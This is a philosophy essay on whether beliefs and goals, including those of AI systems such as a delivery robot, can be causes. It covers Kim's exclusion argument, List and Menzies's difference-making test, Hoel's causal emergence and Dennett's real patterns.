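The first premise applies a multiple-realisability argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces to Putnam. The third assumes that physical effects always have sufficient physical causes, which most scientists would accept. The fourth is the *exclusion principle*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives a broader version, in which no event has more than one sufficient cause.

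Philosophers usually allow an exception for cases such as a firing squad, in which two soldiers each fire a fatal shot. But a belief and its physical basis are related differently. We can ask whether the prisoner would have died if only the first soldier had fired. The robot's voltages and surroundings, however, determine whether it has the belief, so we can't sensibly ask whether it would have turned if all the voltages had been the same but the belief had been missing.

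Sober gives a precise sense in which physics leaves nothing out. Let P be all the physical facts at one time, M all the higher-level facts at that time, and B some later event. If P determines M, then

Pr(B | P and M) = Pr(B | P).

Once someone knows all the physical facts, learning the higher-level facts doesn't change the probability of anything that happens later. But someone who knows only the higher-level facts can usually improve their predictions by learning physical ones. For example, someone who knows only that the robot believes Bridge Street is closed would learn more about its future from a report that one of its memory cells is failing.

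If this equation were enough to show that beliefs cause nothing, it would show the same about many other things. A processor's registers and adders supervene on its transistors, which supervene on particles, so by the exclusion principle only the particles would cause anything. If there is no lowest level, as List's framework allows, the principle would apply again at each step down, and nothing at any level would have a cause. This is a good reason to suspect the fourth premise, though it doesn't show where the mistake is.

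### Making a difference

In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies (2009) think it is a mistake to treat whatever is sufficient for an effect as its cause. They mention a man who takes contraceptive pills and doesn't get pregnant. His taking the pills is sufficient for his not getting pregnant, since no man who takes them gets pregnant. But the pills aren't the cause, because he wouldn't have got pregnant without them.

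On their account, a cause has to make a difference to its effect. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if both of these hold across relevantly similar circumstances:

1. If F were present, G would be present.
2. If F were absent, G would be absent.

A heating controller shows how the conditions work. The controller stores a target temperature as a binary number in five memory cells, which stand for 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. It is set to 21 degrees, so the cells hold 10101 (16 + 4 + 1). Any voltage above 2 volts counts as a 1, and any voltage below 0.8 volts counts as a 0. This evening the five cells happen to be at 3.14, 0.21, 3.08, 0.17 and 3.11 volts. The boiler heats the room from 19 degrees and stops when the room reaches 21.

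The stored target meets both conditions. On other similar evenings with the target at 21, the boiler would also stop at 21 degrees. If the target had been different, such as 20 or 22, the boiler would have stopped at that temperature instead.

The exact voltage pattern meets only the first condition. With those five voltages, the boiler would stop at 21 degrees on any similar evening. But if the cells had not held exactly those voltages, they would most likely have held slightly different ones, such as 3.13 volts in the first cell instead of 3.14. Those voltages also encode 21, so the boiler would still have stopped at 21 degrees. By this test, the stored target is a cause of the boiler stopping when it does, but the exact pattern isn't.

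List and Menzies call this *downwards exclusion*, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. Kim had considered only whether lower-level causes exclude higher-level ones. The target still acts on the boiler only through the circuits. Their voltages carry out every step, but the precise values make no difference to the outcome.

### Causes that are too specific or not specific enough

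The philosopher Stephen Yablo had earlier argued that causes should be *proportional* to their effects, with enough detail to produce the effect but no irrelevant detail. He imagined a pigeon trained to peck at all red things and nothing else. The pigeon pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson is sufficient for the pecking, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet one, so it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson. Yablo doesn't treat red and crimson as rival causes, since being crimson is one way of being red.

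List and Menzies treat their two conditions as a way of making proportionality exact. The first condition rules out causes that aren't specific enough, and the second rules out causes that are too specific. They illustrate this with a drug that comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg and cures a patient at 150 mg or more. If a patient takes 150 mg and recovers, "a dose above 50 mg" isn't specific enough, because 100 mg would not have cured him. "Exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 mg would also have cured him. The difference-making cause is a dose of at least 150 mg.

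The same conditions apply to the controller's other behaviour. Earlier in the evening, with the room at 19 degrees, the boiler switched on. The difference-making cause was that the target was above 19, not that it was 21, because a target of 20 would also have switched the boiler on. The right description of the memory therefore depends on the effect being explained, even for one machine on one evening.

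Sometimes the lower-level state causes an effect and the higher-level state doesn't. List and Menzies give the example of a pigeon trained to peck only at crimson things. The controller could likewise have a warning lamp that lights when the voltage in the first memory cell drops to between 2.0 and 2.2 volts, because a cell in that state may soon lose its contents. If the lamp lights while the target is 21, the target doesn't meet the first condition, because nearly all the ways of storing 21 would have left the lamp off. The low voltage meets both conditions. A householder who tries to turn the lamp off by changing the target to 22 is working at the wrong level, because the change leaves the first cell as it was.

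In other cases, the higher-level and lower-level states are both causes. List and Menzies prove that this can happen, and the delivery robot is probably an example. Suppose its program can record a closed street only by setting a marker, or flag, next to the street's name. If the flag for Bridge Street had not been set, the robot would have had no record of the closure and would not have taken the detour. The flag therefore makes a difference to the turn, and so does the belief. Now suppose the program sometimes sets a flag and sometimes deletes the street from the map, depending on how much memory is free. If it had not set the flag, it would have deleted the street, and the robot would have taken the same detour. In that case the flag is too specific, and only the belief, or something equally broad, makes a difference to the turn.

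| Effect | Higher-level candidate | Lower-level candidate | Which makes the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boiler stops at 21 degrees | The stored target is 21 | The exact voltages | The target |
| The warning lamp lights | The stored target is 21 | The first cell is between 2.0 and 2.2 volts | The low voltage |
| The robot turns left, and can record closures in one way | It believes Bridge Street is closed | The flag | Both |
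| The robot turns left, and can record closures in two ways | It believes Bridge Street is closed | The flag | The belief |

The exclusion principle therefore fails as a general truth. List and Menzies conclude that whether a higher-level state is a cause, and whether it excludes a lower-level one, is contingent and has to be settled for each system. So their argument alone doesn't show that anyone's beliefs are causes, which would require finding out how the effects depend on those beliefs.

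### Monkeys reaching for targets

List and Menzies take a real example from the philosopher James Woodward. Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded individual neurons in the parietal reach region of monkeys' brains, which encodes plans to reach for a particular target. The researchers hoped to help paralysed people control devices by thinking about where they want to reach. Their program used each neuron's average firing rate to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

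A neuron can fire at the same average rate with its pulses arranged in many different ways, so many exact firing patterns can encode the same intention. List and Menzies argue that when a monkey reaches for a piece of fruit, its intention causes the reach but the exact firing pattern does not, because without that pattern, another one encoding the same intention would have led to the same movement.

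The experiment supports part of this by showing that average rates carry a good deal of information about where the monkey will reach. But testing the second condition requires knowing what would have happened if the exact timing of the pulses had changed while the averages stayed the same. The recordings alone don't show this, even though the averages predict the reach successfully.

A more general difficulty is that a coarser state can also be described in low-level terms. An average firing rate is coarser than the exact firing pattern, but it is still a neural state, and a neuroscientist can describe it without mentioning intentions. Similarly, the controller's stored target is 21 exactly when the first, third and fifth cells are above 2 volts and the second and fourth are below 0.8. That description mentions only voltages, and it meets both conditions as well as the target does. The test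 therefore counts against the exact microstate as a cause, but not against describing the cause in terms of voltages.

Kim could welcome this and say that the stored target is identical to the coarse pattern of voltages. The first premise of his argument would then be false for this controller, and the target would cause things in the same way as any other physical state. List and Menzies accept that some mental states may be identical to neural ones. The result supports the view that beliefs are causes, but not the further claim that they must be causes of a kind that a lower-level language cannot describe.

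### Controlling the outcome

List uses difference-making to say when an AI system has causal control over its actions. On his account, a system has this control if it is sometimes better to cite its representations and goals as causes of its actions than to cite low-level states, such as those in its algorithm.

He connects this with the idea of a *control variable*, which the philosopher Adina Roskies defines as a parameter that, "when changed, lead[s] to systematic changes in other variables of interest". The controller's target is a good example, because raising it by one degree makes the boiler stop at a temperature one degree higher, anywhere in the range. Changing the voltages has much less orderly effects. Raising the first cell from 3.0 to 3.1 volts does nothing, but lowering it to 0.5 volts changes the stored number from 10101 to 00101, so the target drops from 21 to 5. The same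 drop in the fifth cell lowers the target by only one degree, to 20.

John Campbell, whom List quotes, claims that psychological states are control variables for human actions and that there are none at the physical level. The second claim is too strong for the controller, because an engineer who knows the code can choose any target by setting the five voltages. She has to work out which number she wants and then translate it into voltages, but this method works. Campbell's claim is more plausible for people, because nobody has the code for a human brain. List points out that giving people information and motives usually influences them more effectively than trying to alter their brains directly. This is good evidence that beliefs and desires are useful control variables, but weaker evidence that no physical ones exist, since it may reflect how little neuroscientists can do at present.

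The controller also illustrates a gap in the case for AI systems. Its target is data that its program uses, so the target belongs to the algorithmic level. The example therefore shows that an algorithmic state can be a better candidate for a cause than a hardware state. But List contrasts goals with "the underlying algorithm", so he needs to show that a belief or goal can be a better candidate than an algorithmic state, and the controller example doesn't show that. The robot with two ways of recording a closure comes closer, because no single entry in its memory makes the difference. But a programmer could still define a routine that returns "closed" in either case, and its output would be an algorithmic state that meets both conditions.

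Woodward's account of causation explains these comparisons in terms of *interventions*. Roughly, one variable causes another if someone could change the second by changing the first, without affecting the second by any other route. To find out whether the target matters, an experimenter changes it from 21 to 22, leaves the thermometer and the boiler alone, and sees when the boiler stops. Randomised trials work on the same principle, which List and Menzies count in favour of understanding causes as difference-makers.

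A critic may say that the experimenter hasn't isolated the target, since the voltages might be causing the whole effect. To answer him, she would have to change the target while holding the voltages fixed, which is impossible. Sober notices the same problem with the peg. We can ask what would happen if the particles were different and the peg's size were the same, but the size can't change while every particle stays the same. On a standard theory of "what if" statements, any claim about what would happen in an impossible situation counts as true, so it is true both that the peg would still have failed to fit the round hole and that it would have fitted.

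The critic's demand therefore isn't a fair test of whether the target is a cause, because no state that supervenes on another could pass it. Woodward later adapted his definition so that an intervention on a higher-level variable may also change the lower-level states that produce it. Beebee is confident that some defence of this kind works, and she thinks Woodward's is the most likely to succeed.

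### Objections to difference-making

Kim answered examples like the pigeon by arguing that the causation that matters for the mind is *production*, in which a cause generates its effect, a stronger relation than making a difference. On this view, the voltages in the controller's memory drive current through further circuits until a switch opens, and the number 21 adds nothing further. List and Menzies reply that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, from whom he took the idea, explains what production is. If it means only that the cause is sufficient for the effect in a wide range of circumstances, the man's contraceptive pills count as producing his failure to get pregnant.

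Kim's idea is vague, but the reply doesn't refute it. The pills have no part in any process that keeps the man from getting pregnant, whereas the voltages are part of the process that stops the boiler, so someone can deny that the pills are a cause and still count the voltages as one. *Difference-Making, Closure, and Exclusion* considers the principle that whatever is causally sufficient for an effect is also a cause of it. On that principle, the target and the exact voltages could both be causes, and neither would exclude the other. The claim that the target is a cause is therefore easier to defend than the claim that the voltages are not, and a defender of beliefs needs only the first.

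The test also depends on which circumstances count as similar. The controller's exact voltages fail the second condition because the nearest alternative seems to be another pattern that codes 21. Someone who thought the nearest alternative was an empty memory would get a different answer. List and Menzies admit that the choice depends on context, but suggest that higher-level sciences normally require a causal claim to survive changes in the underlying details. This describes how psychologists and economists talk, and it may be a sensible policy, but Kim could say that it assumes what he denies. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees with List and Menzies that the exclusion argument relies on a biased view of causation, but thinks they put too much weight on whether an effect is sensitive to how a higher-level state is realised.

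An engineer can measure that the controller's voltages drift constantly, by hundredths of a volt, while the boiler still stops at 21 degrees. Her choice of which alternatives count as similar isn't arbitrary, because the machine actually goes through them. Such evidence is much harder to get for a belief that arises once, in one brain.

Laura Franklin-Hall argued in 2016 that proportionality can't explain why higher-level explanations are better, because it depends on which variables someone has already chosen. Suppose the experimenter has only two cards, one crimson and one blue. The pigeon always pecks at the crimson card and never at the blue one, so "crimson" fits the pecking perfectly. "Red" fits better only if the comparison includes other shades of red.

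Widening the choice creates the opposite problem. The boiler will also stop at 21 degrees if someone unplugs it at that moment. "The target is 21, or someone unplugs the boiler when the room reaches 21" fits the effect across more situations than "the target is 21" does, but nobody would give it as the explanation. List and Menzies can exclude the unplugging by counting only evenings when nobody interferes as similar circumstances. But the result then depends largely on that restriction, and their two conditions don't determine how to choose it.

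In 2017 Neil McDonnell went further and argued that anyone who wants to rescue mental causes from the exclusion argument should not rely on proportionality at all. A strict proportionality requirement has awkward results. If a driver is fined for doing 47 miles an hour in a 30 zone, we would ordinarily say that driving at 47 caused the fine, but the requirement rules this out because 46 would have had the same result. It seems better to say that "47" describes the cause in more detail than necessary. On this more relaxed view, proportionality is a guide to good explanations and not a condition for being a cause. The target would then still count as a cause, but so would the voltages.

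### Measuring which level has the stronger causes

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to settle the comparison between levels by measurement. In 2013, he, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued that the causal relations in a system can be stronger at a higher level than at a lower one, which they called *causal emergence*. They measured this strength by *effective information*. An experimenter sets the system to each of its *n* states equally often and records the next state. Effective information is the average number of bits that the next state gives her about the state she set. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

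If *pᵢⱼ* is the probability that state *i* leads to state *j*, and *qⱼ* is the average of this probability over all the starting states, then

EI = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *pᵢⱼ* log₂(*pᵢⱼ*/*qⱼ*).

A state contributes a lot if it reliably leads to a result that other states rarely produce. It contributes little if its results are random or if most other states have the same results.

In a paper of 2017, Hoel used a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven, with a probability of 1/7 each. The eighth state always stays where it is. When the experimenter sets all eight equally often, each is also equally likely to come next, so every *qⱼ* is 1/8. The calculation is then short:

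- Each of the first seven states contributes log₂((1/7)/(1/8)) = log₂(8/7), or about 0.193 bits.
- The eighth contributes log₂(1/(1/8)) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits.
- The average is (7 × 0.193 + 3)/8, or about 0.54 bits.

Grouping the first seven states into one and leaving the eighth on its own gives two groups, each of which always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets both equally often, she can tell from the next state exactly which group she chose, so the effective information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The coarser description therefore scores almost twice as high as the original. Hoel attributes the increase to the removal of noise, since the random moves among the seven states no longer appear.

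For some machines, grouping states can only lower the effective information. If a machine is deterministic and reversible, each state has exactly one successor and exactly one predecessor, so the next state always identifies the state the experimenter set. The effective information is then log₂ *n*, the maximum for *n* states, and any grouping leaves fewer states and a lower maximum. For example, the four-state cycle 1→2→3→4→1 has 2 bits of effective information. Grouping its states into {1, 3} and {2, 4} gives only 1 bit, even though each group always leads to the other, and grouping them into {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives 0 bits.

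In classical mechanics, the complete state of an isolated system fixes both its past and its future, so grouping the states in a complete physical description couldn't raise the score. But digital circuits often merge states, so grouping can raise the score even without randomness. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't determine the input. Suppose that three states of a deterministic machine all lead to the first of the three, while a fourth leads to itself. The machine scores about 0.81 bits, and grouping the three states raises this to 1 bit.

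The main objection is to the assumption that the experimenter sets every state equally often. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee argued in 2022 that this uniform distribution has nothing to do with the system under study. In the eight-state example, the higher level's whole gain comes from changing how often the experimenter sets each state. At the lower level, she sets one of the first seven states 7/8 of the time, but at the higher level she sets the group containing them only half the time. If she keeps the original proportions and describes the results in terms of groups, the higher level scores 0.54 bits, the same as the lower. If she sets the eighth state half the time and divides the other half among the remaining seven, the lower level scores 1 bit, the same as the higher.

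Hoel can defend the uniform distribution as the equivalent of a randomised experiment, in which researchers assign treatments evenly so that the results reflect the treatments and not how common they are. That is a reason to use even proportions at whichever level the experimenter works. But it gives her no reason to weight the eight states evenly rather than the two groups, and the comparison between the levels depends on that choice. The measure also doesn't address goals, since neither group in the example represents or wants anything.

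In 2022 Renzo Comolatti and Hoel reported that higher levels also tend to score higher on more than a dozen other measures of causation, which suggests that the result isn't specific to effective information. Hoel's revised theory, published in 2025, is based on how sufficient and how necessary a state is for its effects, two properties that are close to List and Menzies's two conditions. In the revised theory, several levels of the same system can each make their own contribution, whereas the original theory singled out the level with the highest score.

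## Whether ascribed beliefs and goals are real or only useful

List and Menzies's test can show that a robot's belief made a difference to its route only if the robot has a belief. An *instrumentalist* denies that it literally has one. On this view, talk of beliefs and goals is a tool for predicting behaviour and only has to predict it well. A *realist* holds that some ascriptions of beliefs and goals are true. Dennett tried for years to find a position between the two and often compared beliefs with centres of gravity.

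Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. An engineer can work out whether a loaded lorry will tip over by treating its whole weight as acting at one point, even if that point lies in the empty air between two crates. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) notes that critics attacked the comparison from opposite sides. Peter Smith thought that centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions, while Fred Dretske thought they were obviously real. Dennett adds that anyone can define an equally precise but useless point, such as the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he has ever lost. He argues that beliefs are more like centres of gravity than like the sock centre because they describe a pattern.

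### A bar code of 900 dots

Dennett's simplest example is a printed frame of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame contains five black squares separated by white ones. He printed six versions with different amounts of random noise, and nobody can see the squares in the noisiest one.

Someone can always send one of these frames to a friend as a *bit map*, which gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits. The dots are random if no shorter message will do, a definition Dennett takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. If there is a pattern, the sender can use a shorter description, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, …". Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description.

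Information theory gives the size of the saving. If noise flips a share *p* of the dots, the best possible code for the exceptions needs about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The table compares this with a plain list of exceptions, which needs 10 bits to identify each flipped dot.

| Noise | Flipped dots | Plain list | Best possible code |
|---|---|---|---|
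| 1% | 9 | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

At 10% noise the plain list saves nothing, but a better code still halves the message. The sender and her friend could number every possible set of 90 flipped dots in advance, and she could send only the number of the right set. The pattern is therefore still there at 10% noise, though someone who knew only the plain list might conclude that it had gone. It is gone at 50% noise, because no code is shorter than the bit map.

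The sender also has to describe the bars themselves, which we can suppose takes 30 bits. At 40% noise, the best code for the exceptions saves only 26 bits, so mentioning the bars makes the message longer. In a frame ten times as large, with the same bars and the same noise, the code saves 261 bits, so mentioning the bars makes the message shorter. A pattern may therefore be too faint to count as real in a small sample but easily count as real in a large one. Similarly, a single left turn is little reason to ascribe a belief to a robot, but a year of well-chosen detours may be a good reason.

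Chaitin's definition has a practical drawback, because no program can work out the length of the shortest description for every string of digits. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, therefore uses a measure that people can calculate for a given set of models. It adds the length of a model *M* to the number of bits needed to correct the model's errors about the data *D*:

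total length = *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*).

His example is the string 0110111001101110. For simplicity, he counts one bit for each wrong digit and ignores the bits needed for the instruction to repeat.

- Repeating "01" eight times costs 2 bits and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12.
- Repeating "01101111" twice costs 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10.
- Writing out the whole string costs 16 bits and makes no errors.

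Repeating "01101111" is the best of these three models. Repeating "01101110" twice would be better still, since it takes 8 bits and makes no errors. The measure ranks only the models that someone has thought of, whereas Dennett's criterion covers every possible description.

Gładziejewski also holds that whether a description shortens the data is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on the observer. But how much detail observers can do without, how many errors they will accept and how much calculation they can do depend on their purposes and abilities. Dennett similarly allows that one person may want an exact copy of a frame, while another is happy with "bar code with 25% noise" or just "bar code".

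### From dots to a chess player

Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to extend his argument from dots to beliefs. The game runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. A cell with exactly three "on" neighbours is on at the next step. A cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell is off. For example, three "on" cells in a horizontal row become a vertical column. The cells at the ends of the row have one "on" neighbour each and go off, the middle cell has two and stays on, and the cells just above and below the middle have three and come on.

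A glider is an arrangement of five cells that changes shape and then reappears after four steps, one cell down and one cell to the right. No cell ever moves, but describing the grid as though gliders move is efficient. In a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a bit map takes 10,000 bits, a list of the five "on" cells takes 70, and a glider's position, direction and current shape take about 18. An observer can also use this last description to predict that the glider will be ten cells further down and ten further to the right after 40 steps, if nothing gets in its way.

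With enough gliders and similar parts, someone could build a computer in the grid. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing a general-purpose computer would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be 3 kilometres across. Dennett imagines such a machine playing chess against itself. An observer could predict its next move by calculating the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or she could adopt the intentional stance and work out White's best move in her head.

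The chess player fits Dennett's criterion less neatly than the bar code does. Knowing White's goals isn't enough to reproduce even one frame of the grid. The low-level description is also shorter than it looks, because the rule and the starting frame determine every later frame. Here the intentional stance mostly saves calculation, by ignoring nearly all of the detail.

The criterion works better when the data are the player's moves rather than the cells. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves each turn and always chooses one of six sensible ones. If we know only the rules, recording a move takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If we also know that the player is trying to win, it takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Over a game of 40 moves, the record shrinks from 196 bits to 103. Working out which moves serve the goal takes computation, and describing the goal adds bits to the record, but the description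 is needed only once, however many games the player plays. On this reading, an ascribed goal is real if it shortens the record of what a system does, even though it leaves out almost everything about how the system does it.

Dennett thinks that ascribing beliefs and goals saves just as much effort in predicting people. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, although nobody could do so by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles.

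### Martians on Wall Street

Ten years earlier, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) had defined a believer as any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively. This definition seems too broad, because a lectern behaves exactly as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so ascribing beliefs and desires to it doesn't help us predict its behaviour. For people, animals and computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

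But what is practical depends on who is predicting. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They can calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing share index days ahead, without treating anyone as a believer. If people count as believers because predicting them from physics is too hard for us, they seem to be believers only relative to weak predictors.

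Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and they predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. They would still not see that the market would have reacted the same way if he had placed the order with any of countless other movements, or if a colleague had placed it. Dennett says people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

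This answers the charge that believers exist only relative to weak predictors, but it doesn't show that the Martians need the concept of belief. They could calculate what would have happened if the broker had used another finger, and find that the market would have done the same thing. By repeating this for many variations, they could discover which differences matter. By doing more physics, they would then have found a grouping of physical events much like the C/D grouping of the four-state machine. Dennett could answer that they would still need a short way to state what the members of the group have in common, and that "orders for 500 shares" is the only one anybody has.

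In a second story, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers her telephone. The human hears her mention that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and ask him to pick up some wine. He predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by tracking every vehicle on the roads, including one five miles away that Mr Gardner has to brake to avoid. Dennett thinks the human's success would look like magic to a Martian who didn't use the intentional stance.

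However, a Martian who can only trace particles forward would be just as puzzled by someone who predicts that a marble dropped into a bowl will come to rest at the bottom. That person doesn't need to know how often the marble will bounce and doesn't ascribe any beliefs to it. The story therefore supports the reality of patterns that survive changes in detail, but many such patterns have nothing to do with minds.

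Another flaw, which Dennett points out, is that the Martian already uses the intentional stance when it treats the human as an opponent who wants to win. He uses this to support his own view, arguing that any being that observes, predicts and communicates must see itself as having beliefs. Such a being might not notice that people have beliefs too, but it would still have the concept of belief.

### Five views of the same success

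In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares his view with those of four other philosophers. They all accept that people predict each other well, or at least seem to, by ascribing beliefs, but they explain this differently.

| Philosopher | What a belief is | Why ascribing beliefs works |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | A structure in the brain, like a sentence in an inner language | These structures cause behaviour, though other causes interfere |
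| Davidson | A real state that people can describe in several equivalent ways | Behaviour has the pattern that the ascriptions describe |
| Dennett | A pattern in what someone does and is disposed to do | The pattern is real, but a rival pattern may be equally real |
| Rorty | Part of a shared way of talking | The success may come from people agreeing with one another |
| Churchland | Nothing, because the theory of beliefs is false | The theory is a rough guide that neuroscience will replace |

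Dennett calls Fodor's view "industrial-strength Realism" and his own "mild realism". If Fodor is right, the brain contains a clean pattern, and errors and distractions blur it on its way into behaviour. Dennett made his first set of frames in a similar way, with a program that drew perfect bars and then added noise. But he also made bars by scattering black dots most thickly around five vertical lines, then repeatedly placing a small window on the frame and changing the dots inside it to match the majority. The blurred bands gradually became bars with sharp edges, although the program contained no perfect bars to begin with.

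Dennett suggests that beliefs look sharper than they are because, whatever goes on in a person's brain, she has to report it in separate words, which forces her to be more definite than she was. He illustrates this with a joke about a waiter who responds to an order for baked beans by asking how many.

People also have far more beliefs than they have ever put into words. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators in a debate about linguistics and language models, repeats Dennett's example of someone who believes the moon isn't made of cheese but has never thought about it. It concludes that probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief. Fodor's view is easier to defend if it covers only the beliefs a person is currently using to reason, and she works out the rest when she needs them, as the delivery robot works out the length of a detour.

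Dennett, too, thinks that whether a system has beliefs depends partly on what is inside it. A thermostat that switches a boiler on and off could equally well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so he thinks it has hardly any beliefs about heat in particular. As engineers add a camera to detect shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it becomes harder to find another job the device could do without changes to its organisation, and more reasonable to say that its states are about this room and its temperature. Behaviour this varied requires a complicated interior, but Dennett doesn't require that interior to contain a separate structure for each belief.

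Dennett answers Rorty by comparing the intentional stance with astrology. Astrologers also find detailed patterns in human affairs, and many people agree with them, but nobody gets rich by betting on those patterns. Agreement alone can't explain why predictions based on beliefs succeed when the outcome doesn't depend on what the predictors think. Dennett concedes to Churchland that a complete account of the neurons would predict some of what looks like noise from the intentional stance. But if that account is almost as long as the bit map, few people will give up predicting behavior from beliefs in order to use it. Churchland's view requires neuroscience to find a description that is both more accurate and reasonably short, and Dennett regards the expectation that it will as a hunch.

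### Two ascriptions that predict equally well

Dennett and Davidson disagree about what it means when two people ascribe different beliefs to someone and both predict that person's behavior well. Davidson compared the two ascriptions to temperature scales. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and having two scales doesn't make temperature any less real.

Dennett thinks this comparison makes the problem look too easy, because the two scales can never lead to different predictions. He imagines that Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella. Their interpretations agree in outline but treat different parts of her behaviour as noise, so the two men sometimes disagree about what she will do next, perhaps even about whether she will kill herself. One of them will be right about that, but the other may have been right in other disagreements.

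Suppose that Brown and Jones watch the robot at 200 junctions, where it can turn left or right. Brown thinks it wants to keep its trips short, and Jones thinks it wants to avoid crowds. They make the same prediction at 180 junctions and are right at 170 of them. They disagree at the other 20, where each is right ten times, so both are right at 180 of the 200 junctions. If either could tell in advance when the other would be right, he could improve his own account. Dennett claims that sometimes nobody can do this, and that there is then no further fact about which interpretation gives the real beliefs. On this view, both patterns exist, and which one to use is a practical choice.

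With the robot, however, engineers can also inspect the program. If they find that it stores the lengths of streets and has no information about crowds, most people would say that Brown was right about what the robot wants. Dennett would answer that the engineers have moved to the design stance, and that Jones's pattern still exists in the robot's behaviour. Both points are true, but a pattern that exists only because short streets happen to be quiet doesn't support Jones's claim about what the robot wants. Dennett's claim is more plausible when the internal workings favour neither account, as they might if Ella's brain contained nothing that matched the goals Brown and Jones ascribe to her.

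Two schemes for ascribing beliefs to the same system may work equally well. In 1981 Dennett thought such cases mattered in theory but were negligible in practice for people. He also denied that they make belief subjective, because it is an objective fact that the two schemes work equally well and that no known scheme works better.

### Evidence of agency, or its definition

Dennett ties being a believer to being predictable as one. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) summarises his position as the view that psychological real patterns are both necessary and sufficient for mental states, and applies it to the characters that appear in conversations with chatbots. List quotes Dennett as saying that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. List thinks that many people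 will find this too dependent on the interpreter, so he treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

On Dennett's definition, any system that the intentional stance predicts well enough is an agent, which is why Stich's remote-controlled puppets were awkward for him. List can say that the stance's success with the puppets was misleading evidence of agency. He can also allow for an agent that nobody can predict, perhaps because its goals are too strange. He therefore needs a definition of agency that doesn't depend on the stance's success. He defines an agent as something that acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how they are to be. A system's internal workings can then help to show whether it has such representations.

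Treating predictive success as evidence also gives List his own reason for excluding the lectern. A driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive because people who can't drive rarely get one. The prediction that the lectern will stay where it is will succeed whether or not the lectern has desires, so its success is no evidence of desires. A long record of successful predictions about varied behaviour is better evidence, provided that a system without goals would be unlikely to behave the same way.

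The evidence may support agency without supporting any particular belief or goal. Brown and Jones both treat the robot as an agent, so their combined success is evidence that it is one. But it is no better evidence that the robot wants short trips than that it wants to avoid crowds. Someone who accepts List's realism could hold that one of these goals is the right one to ascribe even if nobody can tell which, or could agree with Dennett that the robot is an agent whose goals are partly indeterminate. List's inference from success to agency is compatible with both views.

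### Reading the world off a description

List uses a similar inference for levels in general, and *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* gives two arguments that levels of description correspond to levels in reality. The first is formal and relies on the fact that every language, in List's sense, determines its own set of worlds. But an astrologer's vocabulary does this too, so the argument can't show that a vocabulary describes anything real. The second is a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. If science works so well by using several levels of description, he says, it would be a kind of miracle if nothing in reality corresponded to them.

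In *Levels of reality*, the philosopher John Heil rejects this kind of inference. He thinks people believe in levels of reality because they implicitly accept a "Picture Theory" of language, which holds that we can read off features of the world from our descriptions of it. On his view there is one reality without levels. Psychology and other sciences can keep their own terms, even if nobody can translate them into physics, because using a separate vocabulary doesn't commit anyone to a separate layer of reality.

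Heil's objection is strongest against the idea of an extra layer. A philosopher who denies levels of reality can accept that the robot believes Bridge Street is closed, and say that the robot's circuits and surroundings make this ascription true. The ascription's success is evidence that it is true, but not of anything beyond the circuits and surroundings. List's view might not require anything more, since he rejects the version of levels in which each has its own objects, and by a level of reality he means a set of facts that may supervene on lower-level facts. He and Heil still disagree about whether the facts about belief are distinct facts or the same facts under a coarser description, but neither answer supports the critic's claim that the robot has no beliefs.

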